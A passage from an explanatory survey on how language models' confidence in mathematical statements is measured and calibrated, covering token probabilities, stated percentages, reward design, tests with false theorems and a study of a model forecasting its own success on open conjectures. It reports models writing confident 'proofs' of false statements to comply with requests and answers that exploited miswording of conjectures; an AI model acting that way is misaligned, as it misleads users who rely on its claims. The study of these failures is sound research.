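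- Credences respond to relevant arguments, including arguments that fall short of proof, but not to repetition, order or irrelevant material.

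## Asking a language model whether a mathematical statement is true

There are four main ways to get a credence from a language model: reading off the probability it gives to the word "true", asking it for a percentage, asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, or training a separate classifier on its answers or internal activity. These methods can give very different numbers for the same model and statement.

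Most of the evidence comes from problems with a definite answer, such as a number. The model produces an answer, and researchers measure its confidence that the answer is right. "The answer is 42" is a mathematical statement, so these experiments test credences, but only in statements that the model generated.

### The probability of the word "true"

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used these probabilities in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and looked at the probabilities of the two words:

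P(True) = probability of "True" / (probability of "True" + probability of "False")

A user can ask a language model whether a conjecture is true and compute P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" divided by the total it assigns to "True" and "False". If the model assigns 0.6 to "True", 0.2 to "False" and the rest to other words, P(True) is 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. The models were better at judging an answer when the prompt also included several of their other attempts at the question.

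The method works less well when a model writes out long reasoning before its verdict, as most current models do. By then the reasoning has usually settled the verdict, so the model gives the final word a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured this effect in five small open models on three sets of school-level word problems. On the hardest set, Qwen3-8B-Thinking got 81% of the answers right, and the probabilities of its answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.190. A model that gave every answer a probability of 1 would have had the same ECE. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer was true lowered the ECE only to 0.183.

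For every model and problem set, averaging the token probabilities over the whole solution gave a lower ECE than averaging them over the final answer alone. The probabilities tended to rise over the course of solutions that ended correctly and fall in those that did not. But this average measures how predictable the text was to the model, and on the hardest set the ECE for Qwen3-8B-Thinking was still 0.144.

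With enough solved problems, one can also correct the probabilities afterwards. Isotonic regression replaces each raw score with the success rate observed around that score, while keeping the scores in order. For Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest set, it reduced the ECE of the answer-token probabilities from 0.622 to 0.064, and as few as 50 solved problems were often enough for a large improvement. The correction cannot fix cases where a wrong answer scored higher than a right one, and it may not work elsewhere. When Ma and colleagues applied a correction fitted to a Qwen model to a Llama model on the same problems, the ECE rose by 0.458. Open conjectures have no known answers, so one would have to fit the correction on easier mathematics.

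### A percentage stated in words

Asking for a percentage works with any model, including commercial ones that do not reveal their token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. Fifty of the questions were multi-step calculations, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result.

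Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best overall Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. On the calculations, nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose stated probabilities across the whole test were nearly all either close to 25% or above 80%.

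A model can easily be well calibrated on problems it almost always gets right, by stating 97% every time. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 much harder competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 54% of them, and its stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.431, measured with a smoothed version that doesn't use fixed bands. GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-Next had AUROCs of 0.519 and 0.496, so their percentages were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Open conjectures are harder still, and Khaitan and colleagues studied how a model's confidence relates to its performance on those.

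The percentage a model gives can also be ambiguous. If a model has just written a proof and the user asks how confident it is, the number could be the probability that the proof is correct, that the statement is true or that a grader will accept the answer. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out, stated probabilities may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

### Agreement among repeated answers

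Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can lead to different reasoning and a different verdict. If 14 out of 20 answers are "true", one can use 0.7 as the credence. This avoids the problem with P(True) in models that reason first. Although each verdict may have a probability close to 1 given the reasoning before it, the proportion averages over many lines of reasoning.

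With 20 answers, the standard error is about 0.1. More answers reduce it, but they only give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers "true", and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Ma and colleagues tried a variant that needs less computation. They kept one solution fixed, randomly switched off parts of the network (a technique called dropout), and measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens varied. For Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest problems, this gave an ECE of 0.152, compared with 0.333 for P(True). However, they had to choose a dropout rate for each model and problem set, and the method cannot detect when a different line of reasoning would have led to a different answer.

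### A trained classifier

An alternative to asking the model is to train a classifier on statements or answers whose truth is known. The classifier learns to predict truth from the model's written answer or from its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes the text. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before seeing any particular answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of questions and carried over in part to new kinds, where they were poorly calibrated.

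That weakness matters for conjectures, because a classifier can only learn from settled statements, and those may be easier to judge than open ones. For example, false statements in a training set may contain crude errors, which a classifier could learn to spot without learning much mathematics.

### Why training on prediction can produce calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This training reduces the model's average loss. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

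Suppose the training text contains many mathematical statements followed by the word "true" or "false". For one group of these statements, the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9, but "true" comes next only 70% of the time. The average loss on that word is −(0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1), or about 0.76. If the model gave "true" a probability of 0.7, the loss would be about 0.61, so training pushes the probability towards the observed frequency.

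*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument. Let A be the set of all texts to which the model gives more than some fixed probability. Let M be the share of the model's own output that falls in A, and T the share of the training text that does. If we multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, the average loss changes with s at the rate M − T at s = 1. If M and T differ, a small change in s, either up or down, will therefore reduce the loss. So M must equal T in any model whose loss can't be reduced this way.

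This is a weak form of calibration, since it compares two totals for a single cutoff. It also concerns what people wrote, which may not be true. If mathematicians have been too confident about a type of conjecture, a model that predicts their writing well will be too confident in the same way. For a new conjecture that nobody has discussed, the model must extrapolate, and the argument gives no guarantee.

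### How later training damages or restores calibration

After the first stage, developers usually train the model with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before this stage and worse calibration after it.

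Kalai and colleagues blame a common grading method for models' tendency to guess confidently. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. This method also ignores any percentage attached to the answer, so it doesn't correct percentages that are too high.

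Wu and colleagues looked for rewards that would fix this. They first gave the model a threshold t in the prompt and told it to answer only if its chance of being right was above t. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. In practice, the model's refusals hardly depended on t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer cost nothing.

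They then had the model state a probability p with each answer and averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For each threshold, they treated the model as answering if p was at least t and as abstaining otherwise. They also rescaled the rewards, so that a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. With v = 1 for a correct answer and v = 0 for a wrong one, the average works out to

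reward = 2pv − p² = v − (p − v)²

The model earns a point for a correct answer and loses the squared error of its stated probability. If it states probability p and is right with probability q, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is largest when p = q, where it equals q². Under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it was sure were wrong and stating 0%. That strategy earns nothing here, so the reward encourages the model both to solve the problem and to state its chances honestly.

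Another option is to use the critic that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside the model. The critic predicts the final reward from the text so far, and training reduces the squared error of its predictions. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the critic's prediction at the last token estimates the probability of a correct answer.

Wu and colleagues tried these methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, with competition mathematics as the training data. The table gives results on the 100 hard problems. The column "Brier score at base rate" shows the score each model would have received if it had given its overall success rate as the probability that each answer was correct.

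| Model or method | Correct | Smoothed ECE | Brier score | Brier score at base rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, original | 29% | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.206 | 0.715 |
| With right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.231 | 0.786 |
| With reward for accurate p | 40% | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.239 | 0.902 |
| Critic value at last token | 39% | 0.061 | 0.141 | 0.237 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.218 | 0.706 |
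| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.248 | 0.699 |

After training with right-or-wrong rewards, this model's calibration was still very poor, though no worse than before. The new reward greatly improved calibration without making the model less accurate. GPT-5 solved far more problems, but its Brier score was only slightly better than if it had stated 68% every time.

The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On a set of obscure factual questions, the model trained to state accurate probabilities had a smoothed ECE of 0.459, compared with 0.821 for the original model. The critic, which had the best calibration on mathematics, scored 0.665. Both had learned from competition problems with short answers, so their calibration on research conjectures could be much worse than in the table.

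### Critic values partway through a solution

A critic produces a value at every token, but Wu and colleagues found that these values can't be used to find the step where a solution goes wrong. The value fell when the model found a contradiction, when it resorted to guessing or checking cases one by one, and when it had used many tokens without much progress. But it did not fall at the earlier mistake that had caused the contradiction. Similarly, the value rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that had led to it.

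Wu and colleagues explain this by saying that the critic's value partway through is the probability that the final answer will be right, not that the current step is right. A model can notice a mistake and still finish correctly, or write a series of correct steps that lead nowhere. This is probably only part of the explanation, since a perfect forecast of the final result would usually drop at a serious mistake too. The critic seems to have missed the mistakes when the model made them and reacted only when the text showed that something was wrong.

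They trained the model to state a probability for each step of its final solution. The training data recorded only whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the step probabilities into one number. Multiplying them gave poor results for single steps, because the model could be too confident about every step and still give a wrong solution a suitably low overall probability. For example, ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%. Using the lowest step probability instead rewarded the model for identifying the weakest step. This raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.617 in the original model to 0.788, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct.

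### False theorems presented as true

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested whether language models notice when a user asks them to prove a false statement. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a language model use the solutions to turn them into plausible but false statements. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medalist then checked and edited the results, leaving 504 problems.

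One original problem is to find all functions f from the integers of at least 10^100 to the integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y), where c is a fixed positive integer. The altered version is to prove that some such function is not zero everywhere. A model passed if it pointed out the error or proved the original theorem instead, and failed if it presented a proof of the false statement. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

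GPT-5 did best of the ten models, but it still "proved" 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70%. Most models failed more often when they could not solve the original problem. On proof problems, GPT-5 failed on 48% of the altered statements if it had not solved the original and on 22% if it had.

Several remedies helped, but none solved the problem:

- Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before starting reduced its failures by 34 percentage points.
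- Training Qwen3-4B on good responses to altered problems reduced its failures only from 56% to 51%.
- Having Qwen3-235B write four responses and pick the best reduced its failures by 9 points. It often chose a false proof even though another of its four responses had avoided the trap.
- Choosing among 16 responses by the model's stated confidence made little difference. The best result, a reduction of 6 points for Qwen3-235B, came from choosing the response with the *lowest* confidence.

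MathArena, an evaluation platform for mathematics, runs a similar test, called BrokenArXiv, with research-level statements. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the procedure, which takes results from the abstracts of very recent papers and changes each one so that it contradicts the original. The model is then asked only to try to prove the altered statement. It gets two points if it says the statement is false or admits that it cannot prove it, usually one if it proves a corrected version without mentioning the change, and none if it claims to prove the statement as given. The test relies on the original results being correct, although the procedure filters out papers by authors without other work in the field, and a person reviews every statement.

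GPT-5.5 scored 72% of the available points. GPT-5.4 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 16%, Kimi K2.6 14% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and there seem to be no published results for later models, which may do better.

Mathematical ability alone is unlikely to explain these differences. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 95% for GPT-5.4, and 74% on research questions with definite answers, compared with 67%. But on the false statements, it scored almost twice as high as GPT-5.4.

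### Why an attempted proof is weak evidence of belief

A model's attempt to prove a false statement doesn't show that it gives the statement a high credence, because a model that has learned to follow instructions may produce a proof when asked for one, whatever credence it would state if asked. The request is also evidence that the statement is true, since textbooks and exams rarely include requests to prove false statements. A model might therefore reasonably give a statement a higher credence after "prove that" than after "is it true that".

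*Beyond Benchmarks* includes an experiment that helps to separate belief from compliance. For 56 statements from the March 2026 test, three models had to say whether the altered version and the true original were each true or false.

| Model | Score when asked to prove false statements | False statements called false | True statements called true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13.8% | 60.7% | 81.3% |
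| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 41.1% | 52.7% |

The first column includes part marks for quiet corrections, so it is not strictly comparable with the others, but the difference is still large. Gemini identified 61% of the false statements when the prompt asked for a verdict but earned only 14% of the points when the prompt asked for a proof. Much of its failure on the main test therefore seems to come from following the instruction to write a proof. Some of it reflects wrong beliefs, or at least wrong verdicts, since Gemini accepted about 39% of the false statements even when asked for a verdict.

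A model's attempt to prove a statement is stronger evidence that the statement is true if the model rarely tries to prove false ones. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and a model tries to prove all the true ones and 86% of the false ones. An attempt then raises the probability that a statement is true from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.86), or about 54%. If the model tried to prove only 28% of the false statements, roughly in line with GPT-5.5's score, an attempt would raise the probability to about 78%.

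An objection is more informative, because it goes against the request. But how informative it is depends on how often the model also objects to true statements, which the main BrokenArXiv test can't measure because it contains only false ones.

### From verdicts to probabilities

A verdict of "true" or "false" can be turned into a credence if we know how often the model is right on true statements and on false ones. Gemini labeled 81% of the true statements and 39% of the false ones as true. If half of all statements are true, one that Gemini labels true has a probability of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.39), or about 67%, of being true. One that it labels false still has about a 24% chance of being true. A neutral question is therefore better than a request for a proof, but Gemini's answers on this material justify only moderate credences. The answers are also inconsistent in at least a fifth of cases,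 where Gemini must have labeled both the original statement and the contradictory version as true.

In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model to give such verdicts. They used 3,026 pairs of true and false statements based on research papers, and the model earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. On 400 new statements from later papers, half of them true, training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 63.75%. The original model's score was low partly because it ran out of tokens before giving a verdict on 38% of the statements. When it did give a verdict, it was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing at random.

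After training, the model rejected 79% of the false statements, but it also rejected 51.5% of the true ones. If half of the statements are true, one should be about 70% confident that a statement is true when the model accepts it, and about 39% confident when the model rejects it. These figures depend heavily on the proportion of true statements. If nine in ten were true, only about 15% of the statements the model rejected would be false.

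These figures are also a reason to include true statements in a test. Cheng and colleagues found that their training raised the detection rate from 40% to 87% on a BrokenArXiv set of only false statements when the prompt asked for a disproof. They treat this result with caution, because a model that called everything false would have scored 100%.

Verdicts alone cannot show whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated. There seems to be no 2026 study that asks models for probabilities on true and false mathematical statements and compares them with the known answers. Such studies do exist for other subjects. For example, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) evaluates P(True) and several other scores on 48,680 true or false factual statements in eight languages.

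The BrokenArXiv pairs would suit a mathematical version well, because the papers are too recent for most models to have learned the answers. Researchers would only have to ask for a percentage instead of a verdict.

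## Asking a language model whether it can settle an open conjecture

Someone deciding which conjectures to give a language model needs forecasts of whether it will settle each one. Researchers can test these forecasts even on conjectures that stay open. In the most direct test so far, Khaitan and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its own results on 100 conjectures and then attempt all of them.

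### How the model chose and attempted the problems

The conjectures belong to geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes such as surfaces of least area. Khaitan and colleagues chose this field because some of them work in it and could judge the answers.

The model compiled the list on August 12, 2026, under instructions to choose 100 open conjectures that, by its own estimate, each had at least an even chance of being settled within a session or two of work. Half had to be fairly well known, though not famous, to avoid a list of easy targets. For each conjecture, the model then gave a probability between 0.50 and 0.99 that it would find a complete proof or counterexample.

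In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) use "in-advance confidence" to mean a model's estimate, before it attempts a task, of how likely it is to succeed. Researchers have studied this much less than a model's confidence in an answer it has already written, but users need it when failed attempts are expensive.

Many instances of the model worked on the 100 problems until September 1. They could search the literature, run calculations, save files and review one another's work. For each problem, they looked for counterexamples, tried to find a proof and recorded the smallest obstacle that remained. Khaitan and colleagues accepted a solution only after a separate instance had checked it.

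The solutions were then formalized in about 13,000 lines of Lean. To check that each Lean statement matched its conjecture, one model translated the statement back into literal English and another compared the translation with the conjecture. The translating model was told to keep any mistakes. This check found errors in two early drafts, one of which omitted part of the conclusion. Some of the proofs assume facts missing from Mathlib. One of these, which settles two linked conjectures about magnetic fields on curved spaces, assumes a compactness theorem.

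### Why 87 problems counted

Eight of the 100 conjectures were already settled when the model made its forecasts. The model had settled two of them itself while compiling the list. One of these was that a certain weighted surface area of a convex body is below 2 in any number of dimensions, which is false because a nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 4.8 has a weighted surface area of about 2.01. Researchers had settled the other six, five of which the model had listed as open.

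The model produced answers to 11 of the other 92 problems. Two answers exploited conditions missing from the wording, so Khaitan and colleagues removed those problems. They also removed three that were not clear true-or-false questions. This left 87 problems, of which the model resolved 9. Other researchers resolved three more after the forecasts, and these three count as failures for the model. The remaining 75 stayed open.

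These choices make little difference to the overall result:

| Problems included | Number | Resolved | Mean forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 100 | 13 | 0.624 | 0.346 | 0.494 | 0.709 |
| Open at the time of the forecast | 92 | 11 | 0.615 | 0.347 | 0.495 | 0.660 |
| The same, with the two flawed answers as failures | 92 | 9 | 0.615 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 0.718 |
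| Open and clearly stated (main analysis) | 87 | 9 | 0.617 | 0.351 | 0.513 | 0.714 |

### Forecasts and results

The 87 forecasts add up to 53.67, so the model in effect predicted about 54 successes. The actual success rate was 10.3%, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 18.5%. The forecasts were too high in every band:

| Forecast | Problems | Resolved | Mean forecast | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
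| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |

The Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 for every problem would have given. But the share of problems resolved rises with the forecast until the last band, which holds a single problem, so the AUROC of 0.714 is above chance.

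A mathematician with time for only some of the problems might have started with the 17 that had forecasts of 0.75 or more. The model resolved 4 of these (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). The difference is large but rests on only nine successes. If these had fallen at random among the 87 problems, at least four would have landed in the top 17 about 7% of the time.

### How much a simple correction would help

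Much of the Brier score comes from the forecasts being too high on average. If we subtract the same amount c from every forecast, the score becomes

Brier score after correction = 0.351 − 2c × 0.513 + c²

where 0.513 is the average excess, 0.617 − 0.103. The result is smallest when c equals that excess, and it is then 0.351 − 0.513², or about 0.087. The corrected averages for the five bands would be 0.01, 0.11, 0.21, 0.31 and 0.39, which are fairly close to the observed shares in the first four. A forecast of 0.50 would become slightly negative, but raising the negative values to 0 changes the score by less than 0.001.

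A forecaster who gave every problem the overall success rate, 9/87, would have a Brier score of 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.093. Even after the correction, the model's ability to tell problems apart improves that score only to 0.087.

Both corrections use the outcomes they are scored on. Nobody knew on August 12 that the success rate would be 9/87 or that the average excess would be 0.513. Calculating the correction for each problem from the other 86 partly fixes this, and raises the scores slightly, to about 0.089 for the corrected forecasts and 0.095 for the constant forecast. But some of the problems are closely related, so the outcomes of the other 86 still contain some information about the one being scored.

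A correction fitted to this list may also fail on another list. Adamczewski found that the best models resolved 43 to 44% of a sample of little-studied conjectures. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), however, the best of five models resolved only 3% of 68 problems chosen for interest and difficulty.

### Mistaking a reduction for a proof

Mathematicians often make progress by reducing a conjecture to a simpler statement that would imply it. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly expressed the confidence that a full proof would justify when there was only a plausible reduction.

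The main example is a conjecture about the critical hyperbolic catenoid, to which the model gave a forecast of 0.85. An ordinary catenoid is the shape of a soap film stretched between two rings, and this one lies in a negatively curved space. The conjecture is that its index is four, which means the surface can be deformed in four independent ways that reduce its area. The model showed that this holds if two explicit expressions have the right signs, and Lean confirmed the reduction. But the model could not prove that they do, so the conjecture remained open.

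The model's highest forecast on an open problem, 0.90, went wrong in a similar way. The conjecture gives the exact index of another minimal surface, and the attempt ended with inequalities that the model could not prove for all the required cases. In other attempts, numerical calculations gave the right sign, but the margin shrank to zero as a parameter approached its limit.

The chance that a reduction works is only one factor in the probability of success. If a planned reduction has a 95% chance of working, and the model then has a 30% chance of proving what remains, the success forecast should be 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. Numerical evidence can make it more tempting to overestimate the chance of success. If a computer finds the right sign in thousands of cases, the conjecture is more likely to be true, but the calculations may give no hint of how to prove it.

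A second forecast partway through might have corrected some of these errors. Khaitan and colleagues could have asked the model for a new probability when it recorded the smallest remaining obstacle for each problem. Barkan and colleagues similarly asked models to update their forecasts after every step of programming tasks.

Extra information does not always improve a forecast. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate their probability of success before, during and after programming tasks. Some models predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than those made in a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration. The equivalent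 for a conjecture would be to ask for the unproved steps before asking for a probability.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

One of the two removed problems was the equation that imposed no condition when a parameter was zero. The model only had to give a suitable function that violated the conjecture's conclusion, and it gave (x² + y²)/2 + x⁴.

The other problem concerned varifolds, a generalization of surfaces that allows several layers to lie on top of one another. According to the conjecture, a varifold of least-area type that touches a smooth minimal surface closely enough at one point must lie inside that surface near the point. The model's counterexample was a flat plane with infinitely many parallel planes above it, stacked ever closer to it. The nearer planes have such small weights that the stack touches the first plane as closely as the statement requires without lying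 inside it. But the original conjecture covers only varifolds whose layers have whole-number weights, a condition that Khaitan and colleagues had left out.

Lean accepted both answers. The check for misformalization also passed them, because the Lean statements matched the conjectures as they had been miscopied from the papers.

Published conjectures can have the same problem. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave models conjectures from recent papers and received counterexamples such as a graph with a single vertex, which the conjectures were probably not meant to cover. Anyone forecasting success therefore has to specify whether an answer to the literal wording counts. The model gave these two problems forecasts of 0.65 and 0.50. Counting the two problems as successes instead of failures would lower the AUROC for the 92 open problems from 0.718 to 0.660.

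### Limits of the evidence

The model's choice of problems probably made it look more overconfident than it would on a random sample. Suppose a model's forecasts are right on average but too high for some conjectures and too low for others. If it keeps only conjectures with forecasts of at least 0.50, it will tend to keep the ones it overrated, so the remaining forecasts will be too high on average.

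The instructions, which allowed no forecast below 0.50, may also have raised the forecasts. A model that could think of only 60 suitable conjectures would have had to return a short list or raise its forecasts for others to reach the minimum. Of the 92 forecasts for open problems, 21 were exactly 0.50. The minimum can't explain the whole gap, because the model resolved only 6 of the 25 problems with forecasts between 0.70 and 0.89. It also means the study can't show whether the model would give low probabilities to problems it has almost no chance of solving.

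The evidence on ranking is weaker than it would be from nine independent successes, because some of the problems are related. One argument settled both magnetic conjectures, and another method settled three linked conjectures about singular points, so the nine successes represent about six separate achievements. Khaitan and colleagues grouped related problems and repeatedly resampled the groups, which gave a 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.407 to 0.906. This interval includes 0.5, the value for random ranking.

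The forecasts' ranking accuracy also differed between lesser-known and better-known problems. Among the 46 lesser-known open problems, the model resolved 8, and the AUROC was 0.730. Among the 46 better-known ones, it resolved only one, and the AUROC was 0.167. It had given that problem a forecast of 0.50, equal to its forecasts for 15 of the failures and lower than those for the other 30. A single success is very little evidence about ranking ability, but these results give no sign that the forecasts would help someone choose among better-known conjectures.

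A much simpler rule, ranking every lesser-known problem ahead of every better-known one, would have done about as well overall, with an AUROC of 0.716 on the 92 problems compared with 0.718 for the forecasts. The forecasts did add information within the lesser-known group, but that result is based on eight successes, five of them from the two groups of linked problems.

Unequal effort could also have produced some of the model's apparent ability to rank the problems. Khaitan and colleagues do not report how much computation or how many attempts each problem received. If the model spent more effort on problems it was more confident of solving, that effort would have helped its forecasts come true.

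The effort allowed can greatly affect whether a model settles a conjecture. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about covering networks with loops, the prompt allowed up to 64 agents to work in parallel and told the model to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. A forecast for a short session would not apply to such an attempt. The time allowed is unclear even in the study by Khaitan and colleagues. The paper refers to one or two focused sessions, but the original list was based on an investigator having several weeks.

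The study also tested only one model, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones, such as GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model might resolve more of these problems, which would narrow the gap between forecast and result even if the model were no better at judging its own chances.

### Why a success forecast is not a credence

These forecasts give the probability that the model will settle a conjecture, whether by proof or disproof. For example, the model gave a forecast of 0.55 for settling a conjecture that would limit the area of certain surfaces in terms of their index. It then disproved the conjecture by constructing spheres whose area grows without limit while their index stays at 1, which counted as a success.

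A failed attempt does not show that a conjecture is false, or even that it is hard to settle, since other researchers resolved three of the problems the model failed to solve.

Asking the model for both the probability a that it will prove the conjecture and the probability b that it will disprove it would give some information about whether the conjecture is true. The success forecast is a + b, and a coherent credence in the conjecture must lie between a and 1 − b. For example, if a is 0.60 and b is 0.25, the success forecast is 0.85 and the credence must be between 0.60 and 0.75. Khaitan and colleagues asked only for the total, and a total of 0.85 is compatible with any credence from 0 to 1.

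If the model overestimates its chance of success, the range will be too narrow. If its real chance is closer to 0.10, with 0.07 for a proof and 0.03 for a disproof, the credence could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.97.

### Forecasts on other research problems

No other 2026 study seems to have had a model forecast its own results on a list of open conjectures. A few studies have tested similar forecasts in empirical research, where an experiment settles each question.

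In Liu's *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), four models looked for ways to predict simulated monthly investment returns. Each model studied 700 months of data and could submit a forecasting method, with a probability that the method would beat the historical average over the next 360 months. All four were too optimistic:

| Model | Mean stated probability | Share that beat the average |
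|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

Runs that produced no usable method count as failures, which may explain part of Qwen's result. For the other three models, the gap was 18 to 31 percentage points, compared with 51 for the geometric analysis conjectures. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but Liu's models did not choose their own datasets, so that kind of selection cannot explain their overconfidence.

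Liu also told the models to predict success only if the evidence passed a conventional statistical threshold. This reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of false claims from 20% to zero when the data contained no real pattern. But it also reduced how often the model predicted success when there was a real pattern, from 59% of cases to 6%.

Feedback from earlier results may not help much either. In Smith's *The Little Scientist* (2026), a model wrote a series of programs to find patterns in DNA and predicted a range for each program's score before testing it. Only 32 to 61% of the scores fell within the predicted range, and most of the others fell below it. The predictions did not improve during a run.

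The most favorable results come from Kanke's *rTaste* (2026). Six models read recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. For each experiment, they set a threshold for the result and gave a probability of passing it. A separate model carried out the experiments. About 37% of the results passed, and the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192. Forecasting each result with the pass rate for experiments based on the other papers would have scored 0.240. Unlike the 9/87 in the calculation above, that rate was not calculated from the outcomes it was scored on.

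Four of the models in Kanke's study gave probabilities that were too high on average, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. The better results may be partly because a small experiment nearly always produces an answer, whereas an attempt at a proof can use up its whole budget without settling the question.

Kanke also tested whether the models had special knowledge of their own proposals. A fresh instance of the same model, which saw only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, forecast the results about as accurately as the instance that had designed them. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a slightly better Brier score, 0.179. The same test would be easy to run on the 87 conjectures. If other models ranked them as well as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did, its forecasts would probably reflect how approachable each problem looks rather than knowledge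 of its own abilities.

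## How AlphaProof and other trained provers estimate the distance to a proof

The value estimate that guides a prover's search is a probability of success in some provers and the number of steps left in the proof in others. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), estimates the number of steps left.

### Searching a tree of unfinished proofs

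Most such provers work backwards from the statement. At each step, Lean shows a proof state, which lists the known facts and the remaining goals. A tactic is a command that replaces a goal with new goals, or with none if it proves the goal.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Suppose n ≤ m, and the goal is to prove n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic for induction on k creates two subgoals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. The first follows directly from the assumption. For the second, another tactic removes the "+ 1" from both sides, which leaves the induction hypothesis. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

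The possible proofs form a tree, with proof states as its nodes and tactics as its branches. To prove a goal, the prover needs only one tactic, but it must prove every subgoal that tactic creates.

If a prover tries six tactics in each state and each leads to one new state, the tree has about 60 million states ten steps down. Many of them are dead ends. Lample and colleagues point out that a weak move in chess doesn't necessarily lose the game, whereas provers often choose tactics that leave an unprovable subgoal and then waste much of their budget on it.

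A language model called the policy suggests tactics and gives each a probability. A prover could extend the state reached by the tactics with the highest combined probability. Because that probability measures how typical the steps look rather than whether they lead to a proof, many provers also have a critic that produces value estimates.

### Critics before AlphaProof

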